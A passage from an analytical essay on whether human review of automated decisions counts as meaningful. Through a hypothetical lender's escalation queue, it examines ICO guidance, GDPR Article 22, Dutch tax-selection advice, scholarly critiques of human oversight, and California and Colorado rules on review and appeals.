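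A person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while the outcome can still change. In the ICO's example, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person reviews the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO concludes that there is no meaningful human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because that work happens long before the system makes a decision about anyone.

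The ICO does not count everything a computer does automatically as a decision. For example, a card machine that rejects cards a shop has decided not to accept is only applying the shop's choice. The lender might make a similar argument about an automatic rule against lending to anyone under 18, but the argument fails for applications that a model scores, because the system evaluates the person instead of applying a fixed rule.

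The consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The guidance was still a draft in June, when the ICO said in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it would withdraw the older guidance once the update was complete. No final version seems to have appeared since, but a lender should check before relying on the draft's wording. The definition in Article 22A, however, is already law.

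### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO published findings on automated recruitment on the same day as the draft guidance. It had engaged with more than 30 employers, according to *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions.

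The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers argued that hiring managers reviewed candidates' "fit" scores, usually on a dashboard, and then chose by hand who went on to the next stage. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to read the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

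In one case study, a tool marked each candidate red, amber or green and gave the manager every candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrated on green candidates, looked at some amber ones, and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treated the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had clicked to reject each candidate.

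In the ICO's contrasting example, involvement is meaningful because a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, has access to other material such as CVs, and then decides. This tool also ranks the candidates, but the recruiter uses its output differently from the manager in the case study. The manager had the information and the power to choose otherwise, but used them only for candidates the system already favoured.

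One hiring round can therefore contain both kinds of decision, because a person may have carefully assessed the successful candidate while no one assessed the rejected one. The ICO says human involvement can work as a safeguard only if it applies "to every candidate, not just those who score highly".

The ICO describes this evidence without counting cases, so it is unclear how common the problem was among these employers. The ICO does cite a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 per cent reported automating rejections entirely.

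### The lender's 9,000 unescalated applications

The lender is in a weaker position than the manager in the case study. The manager at least saw the red candidates' names and had to click to reject them, whereas the credit officers never see the 9,000 applications. The decisions on those applications are solely automated under both European and UK law.

Escalation does improve the lender's position for the other 1,000 applications. If the records show that officers really considered them, those decisions probably fall outside Article 22. But this does not change the legal status of the applications that were not escalated, just as carefully assessing the green candidates did not help the red ones.

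The monthly random sample that would help the lender under the AI Act does not solve this problem. If officers read 200 of the 9,000 decisions before they go out, only those 200 applicants get meaningful human involvement. If officers read them afterwards, the check comes too late to change how the lender took any of the decisions. The ICO's objection to spot checks applies to both versions.

Holding decisions until the evening would be little better. The lender issues about 429 unescalated decisions a day, so an officer who spent an hour going through the list would have about eight seconds for each. That would not meet the ICO's criteria, because nobody could assess an application and the factors behind it in that time.

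The lender would need about 40 officers instead of four to give all 476 daily applications the same 40 minutes. Officers could settle simple applications faster, but even at ten minutes per application, the lender would need ten officers. This cost explains why the lender would look for an exception before hiring anyone, though it does not change what counts as human involvement. The ICO acknowledges that employers buy recruitment tools to reduce human labour.

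### Whether choosing cases for review is itself an automated decision

The per-decision reading can also apply to the escalation step. If software selects which applicants get a human reviewer, that selection might itself be an automated decision about them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considered this in its 2024 advice on the Dutch tax authority's handling of income tax returns.

The tax authority's computers run selection rules on every return. A rule might select first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes. If any rule matches, the return may go to an official. If none does, the system issues a tax assessment without human involvement.

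The Dutch regulator concluded that selecting a return, or not selecting it, is a decision based on profiling. This applies to everyone whose return passes through the rules. A system that marks 1 per cent of cases as risky has also profiled the other 99 per cent as low-risk.

Selection alone does not usually breach Article 22, because its effect is not usually significant. Having to answer extra questions, getting an assessment later, or facing a higher chance that an official finds a mistake is not enough. But the effect can become significant if selection in one year leads to selection in the next, or if the authority automatically stores or shares the result for other uses.

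By the same reasoning, the lender can usually let software send an application to an officer, because a two-day wait would rarely be a significant effect. The effect might be significant if the lender kept a permanent "escalated" mark on the applicant's record and the mark lowered their score the next time they applied, even if the officer had approved the first loan.

When a selected tax return reaches an official, the decision on it normally falls outside Article 22. The official must check whether the assumption behind the selection is true of this taxpayer and know how the selection rule works. Likewise, a credit officer needs to know why the system had low confidence in an application. An officer who sees only the words "manual review" might check the applicant's income when the low confidence was about their identity.

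The unselected returns are more relevant to the lender's case. The Dutch regulator treated the resulting tax assessments as solely automated decisions with legal effects, which are prohibited unless an exception applies. One did apply, because Dutch law allows public bodies to automate decisions that are not based on profiling, and Dutch general administrative law provided suitable safeguards. The assessments were not based on profiling because the system used figures provided by the taxpayer, a bank or an employer, and the profile determined only whether an official looked at those figures.

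The lender could not use the same argument even if it were a public body. Its system uses an applicant's creditworthiness score to decide the outcome, so an applicant whose case is not escalated gets a decision that depends on how the system profiled them. A taxpayer who is not selected for review is instead assessed on their own figures. The lender could come closer to the tax case by separating the scoring from the decision, for instance by using a risk model only to choose files for review and fixed affordability rules to decide the rest.

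The Dutch advice also sets conditions for automated selection where no specific law permits it. The organisation must investigate and address the risk of discrimination in advance, check for discrimination periodically afterwards, and make the selection sufficiently visible to the person concerned. Consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention, and selection must not automatically have other significant effects. The government explained in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that these conditions apply to situations outside the Article 22 prohibition. An organisation cannot use them to justify automated decisions that the article prohibits.

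In August 2025, the regulator asked the tax authority for a plan to test its tools against this advice (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The request followed the tax authority's answers about more than 100 selection tools. For over half of them, the reasons for the selection criteria came from general experience or were undocumented. In some cases no human intervened after selection, or the tax authority did not know whether anyone had. The regulator noted that intervention is not always necessary, particularly where the final decision has no significant effect. But an internal memo says the regulator could not establish whether the tax authority complied with Article 22 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie*, 2025). A lender with several triggers, set by different teams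 over the years, could easily be in the same position.

### How unescalated decisions can still be lawful

A defender of escalation can accept all of this and still deny that a person must take part in every significant decision. Article 22(2) of the GDPR permits solely automated decisions in three situations: when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person affected, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when that person has given explicit consent.

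The contract exception is the obvious one for a lender, but the lender would have difficulty showing that automation is "necessary". It can argue that it could not offer quick online loans at this volume if an officer had to decide each one. An applicant could reply that the lender's officers already decide 1,000 applications a month, so automation is convenient rather than necessary. The lender's argument becomes weaker the more easily it could extend human review to every applicant.

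National law may also fail to provide a valid exception. In the SCHUFA case, the German court seriously doubted that Germany's provision on credit scores was compatible with the GDPR, because the provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards, including measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

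Consent could work if the lender offered a real alternative, for example by letting applicants choose between an automated answer within minutes and an officer's decision within three days. Those who chose the automated answer would have given explicit consent to it. But the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so it would be much harder to defend if applicants had to agree to automation in order to proceed.

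Where the lender relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) sets a stricter limit for sensitive data such as health information. A lender whose system used an applicant's illness to explain missed payments would need explicit consent for that use, or a basis in law for reasons of substantial public interest.

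UK law gives the lender more freedom. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may generally make solely automated decisions if they provide the safeguards, although restrictions remain for sensitive data. The ICO accordingly gave employers the choice to either ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about each candidate, or acknowledge that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

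The per-decision reading is therefore correct that a decision is solely automated unless a person takes part in it, but it would be wrong to conclude that the law requires human involvement in every case. The lender would be wrong to present its 9,000 automated decisions as human ones because officers reviewed 1,000 others. It might then never tell those 9,000 applicants that a system had decided alone, or give them the safeguards that would make the decisions lawful.

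The EU rules could also become more permissive. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package on data law, separate from the AI omnibus that took effect in July 2026. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The current wording applies unless Parliament and the Council adopt the change. If they did, the lender could rely on the contract exception without explaining why its officers decide some applications and not others.

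## The view that oversight mandates ask more than people can deliver

Sceptics think the dispute between the system-level and per-decision readings rests on a doubtful assumption, that people can catch an AI system's mistakes if the law requires it. If they can't, the lender would protect few applicants by extending review from 1,000 applications to all 10,000.

Sceptics predict that reviewers will miss many errors and add some of their own, which experiments or field data could disprove. They also object that a human reviewer lets the people who chose a harmful system avoid responsibility for it. This objection could stand even if reviewers became very good at their work.

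The empirical part of this view also matters for compliance, because a provider could not satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act with a review screen that nobody can use well.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that staff keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so Green's criticism applies more directly to case-by-case review than to supervision of a whole system. Green wrote about governments but considers much of the analysis valid elsewhere.

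Each approach has a weakness. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, although rulings such as the one against Uber have made this harder. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites field evidence that they often don't. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several parts of the United States departed from risk scores, they frequently did so to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

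The judges' example suggests that how often reviewers disagree with the system is not a reliable measure of oversight. The lender's officers might overturn a fifth of the proposals they see and still leave applicants worse off.

Policies that call for "meaningful" input usually set conditions much like the ICO's. Green replies that many reviewers already have the authority to disagree, that explanations of the algorithm can increase trust in wrong advice, and that training reduces automation bias without removing it.

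Green traces these failures to a mismatch that Bainbridge also described. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. This objection is weaker for the lender's escalated applications, because the system's confidence is lowest on those and an experienced officer may well do better. It is stronger for a random sample of the other 9,000, where officers would be looking for rare mistakes.

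Green's second criticism is that the promise of human review makes flawed systems look safe to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion in sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that may not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing. In Green's view, if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have kept the tool out of sentencing until the accuracy improved.

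Suppose the lender's officers had to overturn a third of the proposals in their queue. Green would treat this as a reason to repair the model or stop using it for those applications, while the lender might present it as proof that its oversight works.

The third strand of the argument is about blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

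### Justifying the system before deployment

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify a system in writing before adopting it. Green does not want to remove people and let algorithms run alone. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision calls for and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

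| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

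If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who would do the job, and monitoring after launch. Until such evidence exists, the oversight should be assumed ineffective.

The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. One model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

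This scheme could suit the lender better than the per-decision reading. If its model is accurate and fair, and if a loan decision is mostly a prediction about repayment, automation is the better choice according to the table. Green also warns that too much human involvement can make such decisions worse. The lender could add that it gives officers the 1,000 applications on which the model is least reliable, although Green classifies kinds of decision, not individual cases. But the lender would need evidence for all of this before launch, including that its officers improve on the model's proposals. The approval stage is harder to apply to a private lender, which has no elected council to ask.

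### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank and managers had left a recurring pipe fault unrepaired. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

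Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the crew could have failed.

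The pattern isn't universal. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its manufacturer got the blame. The technician had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the cause by the time the press reported the accidents. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident in which the operator had at least some chance to act. The argument is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

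Suppose a lender's system misreads a new payslip format, understates some applicants' incomes, and proposes refusals with low confidence, so the cases are escalated to a credit officer. The officer's screen shows the income figure, but the payslip is in another program. With a backlog to clear, the officer confirms the refusals. When an applicant complains, the log shows the officer's name and that the officer didn't use the override button, but not who bought the system, who designed the screen, or who decided that four officers were enough to handle the queue.

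The 9,000 unescalated decisions are more like the Therac-25 case, since no officer saw them. That could change if the lender names one employee to oversee the whole system without giving them the data or authority to do so. The employee would then be held responsible for thousands of decisions they could not check.

After the Uber ruling on data protection, the lender has good reason to log every step its officers take, but the same log could make an officer the obvious person to blame. A fairer record would also include what the screen displayed, how many files the officer had that day, and any warnings officers had already given about the system.

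Experiments support the psychological part of this account. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank whose loan processing had gone wrong, for example by discriminating against applicants. The scenarios gave no reason to blame either member. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned the human employee between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the employee. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to choose its actions. The scenarios were imaginary and the studies were not preregistered, so they show a tendency in judgement, not how an employer or a court would act.

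Limiting what an overseer can do may not shift responsibility to the AI or its developer either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, and the study tested a support system that restricted the available interventions. Participants' views of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not differ between conditions.

### "Human in the loop" as a reassuring label

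Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" helps organisations avoid scrutiny. They compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company uses environmental language to make a product look better than it is.

Their argument begins with the metaphor of a human "in the loop". In early work on remotely controlled machines, a sensor sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to the machine, and a person could join this loop. A decision system has no such return path. Information about a loan applicant comes from many sources, and the decision doesn't normally go back to those sources. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed, so the phrase can suggest control where a person merely receives information.

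Wilson and colleagues accept that a loop exists when people give a system feedback it learns from, but this is training, not oversight. They recommend that claims to have a human in the loop be met with questions about whether the person takes part in training or in decisions, what effect the person has, and what evidence shows it. If the person has no evident effect on decisions, the claim is probably humanwashing.

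The lender could truthfully advertise "a human in the loop" because officers decide the escalated applications. Most readers would not guess that the system decides nine in ten applications on its own. The criticism is weaker against Baum and Laux, who define the phrase by what happens if the person does nothing. But their definition leaves out much of what Wilson and colleagues want an organisation to disclose, such as what the person can see and whether intervening makes a difference. *Humanwashing* is a conceptual paper and does not measure how common misleading claims are.

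### The European Data Protection Supervisor's warnings

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, has taken up some of these doubts. Its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and as "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

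These definitions require more than data protection law, because a credit officer could be meaningfully involved in the legal sense without ever improving a decision. But the briefing disclaims any legal interpretation, so the lender would not break the law merely by falling short of its definitions.

Much of the briefing concerns assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of oversight, such as the belief that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that classed suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to organise oversight accordingly. This advice adds to the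 doubt that the SCHUFA judgment casts on the lender's 1,000 escalated decisions.

A second assumption is that operators have real authority to decide. But they may lack the expertise to challenge the system, or fear the consequences if they override it and it was right. In lending, this fear would push officers towards refusal. If an officer approves a loan against the system's advice and the borrower defaults, the lender will see the mistake, but it may never learn that an officer was wrong to confirm a refusal, because the applicant has no loan to repay.

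Management can also weaken a reviewer's authority. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated income matching to recover welfare payments, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices. Many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices issued. A lender that paid its officers by the number of files they cleared would risk the same result.

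The lender might review a random sample of its unescalated decisions. The briefing accepts sampling where volumes are high, but warns that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends samples that represent different groups, and closer scrutiny of high-risk or low-confidence cases.

EDPS agrees with Elish about blame, and says that if an operator misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. Like Green, EDPS calls for institutional review before deployment, such as public evaluation and approval. But much of the briefing is about how to improve human oversight, which EDPS does not treat as futile.

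### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of human review can answer that it doesn't have to be perfect to reduce harm. Suppose the system's proposals are wrong in 100 of the 1,000 escalated applications. If officers correct 40 of these and wrongly overturn 10 sound proposals, 70 wrong decisions remain, which is an improvement even though the officers missed most of the errors. But if they have the same 40 per cent detection rate and wrongly overturn 60 sound proposals, 120 wrong decisions remain, and the lender would have done better without them.

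The outcome therefore depends on the setting, and the evidence is more mixed than the sceptics' conclusion suggests. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Green also accepts that design can improve oversight, for example by having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

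This reply does little to answer the objection about responsibility. Green argues that better review would make it even harder to challenge a system that is unjust when it works as intended, which is how critics describe police facial recognition. The argument is weaker for consumer credit, where a more accurate decision will often help an applicant who can afford the loan. Even there, having good loan officers would not excuse managers who bought a poor model.

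People affected by a decision may also value contact with a person, even if it does not reduce errors. Green cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. This is a good reason to let applicants speak to someone, but a weaker defence of an escalation queue, because an officer may read a file for 40 minutes without the applicant ever knowing. Speaking to an employee also does not protect applicants if that employee can explain a refusal but cannot change it.

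The remaining reply is that evidence of badly designed oversight does not condemn oversight designed well. The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, sets out what good design would require. It judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and gives five preconditions for monitoring and intervention. Applied to the lender, they are:

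- **Available information:** officers can see the payslip as well as the figure the system took from it.
- **Detection:** the screen and the time allowed make a discrepancy noticeable.
- **Interpretation:** officers know whether the discrepancy points to a harmless rounding difference or a misread document.
- **Capability:** officers have the authority, skill and willingness to change the outcome.
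- **Feasibility:** changing it is possible in practice, without costs or delays that would deter them.

In the payslip example, the officer lacked the first and probably the second. The lender could correct both, so that failure would be weak evidence of what officers could do with a better screen. The Polish, Australian and Durham cases also involved conditions that managers could have changed.

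Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, using the template revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore expose weaknesses in a plan, but the exercises did not measure whether oversight designed this way reduces harm, so they don't refute Green's empirical claim.

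The framework also describes limits that better screens won't remove. People find it hard to stay alert through long periods of passive monitoring, and relying on AI can erode the expertise they need to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen where effective oversight isn't achievable. Green is stricter, arguing that an organisation should not deploy a system that depends on human reviewers unless it can show that they improve decisions.

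## Whether review may come after the decision

Much of the sceptics' evidence concerns reviewers who check a system's proposals without a reason to doubt them, whereas an appeal gives the reviewer a reason. If the lender's system misreads a freelancer's payslip and refuses the loan, the freelancer may spot the mistake and send the right figure. An appeal can also get a human to review a refusal that the lender's confidence trigger did not escalate.

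A later review cannot turn an automated decision into a human one. UK law, for instance, requires a person to be involved before the decision is applied. But several laws allow automated decisions as long as people can challenge them, and under those laws appeals may be enough, or nearly enough, to meet the oversight requirement.

### Human intervention under the GDPR and UK law

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must provide safeguards, including the right to human intervention. Offering an appeal does not make either exception apply. Without a valid exception, an automated loan refusal is unlawful even if an officer would have reversed it on appeal.

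Article 22C of the UK GDPR lists similar safeguards, but they are the applicant's main protection because UK law now generally permits automated decisions. The lender must give applicants information about the automated decisions it takes about them, and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A UK lender could automate all 10,000 decisions and have officers read only the refusals that applicants dispute.

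Both laws entitle the applicant to an intervention, not just a reply. An officer who reran the model and reported the same score would not have reconsidered the decision.

### California's three-part test and its appeal exception

California's privacy regulations treat human involvement before a decision differently from human review after it. The state approved the regulations on 22 September 2025 and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. A system a business first uses on or after that date must comply from the start, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) points out.

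The regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in a significant decision. Technology does so when a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) sets out the three things that human involvement requires of a reviewer:

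- knowing how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviewing and analysing the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- having the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions do not apply to the tool. Under this test, the lender's 1,000 escalated applications could fall outside the rules, but the other 9,000 could not.

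An early draft of the test also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions, so it would have included many scoring tools that people consult. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the test to focus on decisions made without human involvement, which it considers riskier, and to make the rules simpler to implement.

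Critics told the California Privacy Protection Agency that a business could now avoid coverage with the bare minimum of human involvement. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, its responses to comments, that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage" and that analysing an output includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. Under that reading, an officer's review would not qualify if it took eight seconds per application. But the agency declined to write "resources, and time" into the regulation itself, so this safeguard depends on how a court reads the word "analyze".

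Some businesses asked for a test close to escalation, under which a reviewer would have to be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate but would not have to review each result. The agency rejected the change, but confirmed that a reviewer does not have to examine all available information.

An appeal has a more limited effect. A business that uses automated technology for a significant decision must normally let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. According to the National Law Review's *California Set to Implement New Privacy Regulations* (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and consider what the person submits to support the appeal. The business must clearly explain how to appeal, confirm receipt within 10 business days and respond within 45 calendar days, which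 it can extend by another 45 days if it notifies the person.

Offering an appeal exempts the business only from having to let people opt out. The business must still carry out a risk assessment, tell people about the technology before using it on them, and explain on request how it reached its decision. A business gains more by involving a reviewer before the decision, because the decision then does not count as automated and none of these duties applies on that basis.

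Significant decisions include providing or denying financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Most of these rules may not apply to the lender, however, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law that covers most of what people submit when they apply for a consumer loan. The rules matter more to a landlord who screens tenants, or to the lender when it hires staff.

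### What a refused applicant can obtain in Colorado

Colorado relies more on what happens after the decision. Its governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The act replaced a 2024 law that had not yet taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the main change as a move from duties of care and risk assessments to notices and rights for the people affected.

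The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, as signed, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers decisions in education, employment, residential property, financial and lending services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits. A system is covered if it "materially influences" such a decision, meaning its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. Scoring, ranking and recommending can all count as material influence.

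This test is much wider than California's. Even if a credit officer reviewed an application carefully, the act would still cover it if the score also affected the result. Someone refused by an officer in the escalation queue could therefore ask for another review. The act does not require a different person to do that review, so the lender could send the file back to the same officer.

After an adverse outcome, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and to explain the applicant's rights. An adverse outcome can be a refusal, or terms so much worse than similar consumers receive that they effectively limit access to the loan. The applicant can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of the decision. Applicants can correct factual errors, such as a misread income, but not opinions,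 predictions or scores.

Under the definition of meaningful human review, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available, which in the payslip example would mean looking at the payslip. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". An officer can still agree with the system, but would need to reach that conclusion from the evidence.

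The largest qualification is that the lender owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act does not define. A lender that already pays officers to read 1,000 files a month would struggle to argue that it can't afford to reconsider a few dozen contested refusals. The argument would be stronger after a faulty update, when 2,000 people might appeal at once, so the qualification could weaken the right when applicants most need it. The act also sets no deadline for finishing a review.

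Other qualifications depend on the sector. An insurer subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms in insurance counts as compliant in its insurance business. Most healthcare providers and health plans covered by federal health privacy law are exempt, except when they make employment decisions. Creditors are still subject to the review requirement, but the notice that federal law already requires them to send after refusing credit can also serve as the Colorado notice if it contains what Colorado requires.

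Only the attorney general can enforce the act. An applicant who asks for a review and hears nothing can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue the lender under the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a business 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, unless the business acted knowingly or repeatedly.

### Colorado's unfinished rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt rules on the notices and the review right by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. The first draft appeared on 11 August 2026. It offered a low and a high threshold for when an output counts as more than a minimal factor, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The choice of threshold would not affect the 9,000 applications that the system decides alone, but it could matter for the other 1,000, where the lender might argue that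 the officer barely used the score.

A revised draft followed on 6 October, with a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the revision kept the January date. The attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. The Chamber objects that this statement is not binding, and wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Banking groups were among those asking for changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

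Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 and that enforcement is suspended. It is unclear whether the suspension covers the new act, because xAI sued a month before the governor signed it and challenged the law that it replaced. In October the attorney general's office was still preparing for 1 January, so the lender would be unwise to treat the lawsuit as a reason to wait.

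### Health insurers in California need a clinician first

California requires a human to make some decisions, rather than review them afterward. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs how health insurers use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that determination and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

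The ban does not mention approvals, so an insurer might let software approve straightforward requests and send every possible denial to a clinician. This is also escalation, but it depends on how much a decision could harm the patient rather than on the software's confidence. Review before a denial matters because a successful appeal may come too late to help a patient who needs treatment soon.

The same rule would be expensive for the lender. If 3,000 of its 9,000 unreviewed decisions are refusals, sending them to officers first would add about 143 files a day. At 40 minutes each, the lender would need twelve more officers. That is a third of the 36 extra officers it would need to review every application, because approvals would still go out automatically.

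### Who appeals and who wins

Figures on appeals against automated loan refusals are hard to find. There is better data on appeals in American health insurance, but people and software both contribute to insurers' decisions, so the data shows how people use appeals, not how accurate AI is.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023 under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older Americans. Patients and providers appealed 11.7 per cent of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the denials they reconsidered. Appeals thus changed fewer than one denial in ten. Appeals were even rarer in plans sold on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov, where KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023 and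 insurers upheld 56 per cent of the appealed denials.

A high success rate on appeal does not mean that most denials are wrong. The US health department's inspector general reviewed a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13 per cent of the denied requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure and the 82 per cent success rate for appeals cover different years, and some appeals succeed because a doctor sends documents that the insurer didn't have before. Even so, the gap between the two figures suggests that people tend to appeal the denials they have good grounds to contest.

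This supports the best argument for appeals, which is that they direct scarce review to the cases where it is most useful. Suppose that 300 of the lender's 3,000 automatic refusals are wrong. If 5 per cent of refused applicants appeal, officers get 150 more files a month, about seven a day, which one officer could handle. If half of those appeals concern wrongful refusals and officers correct them all, 75 applicants get the loan they should have had. If officers instead reviewed 150 refusals chosen at random, they would expect to find only 15 mistakes.

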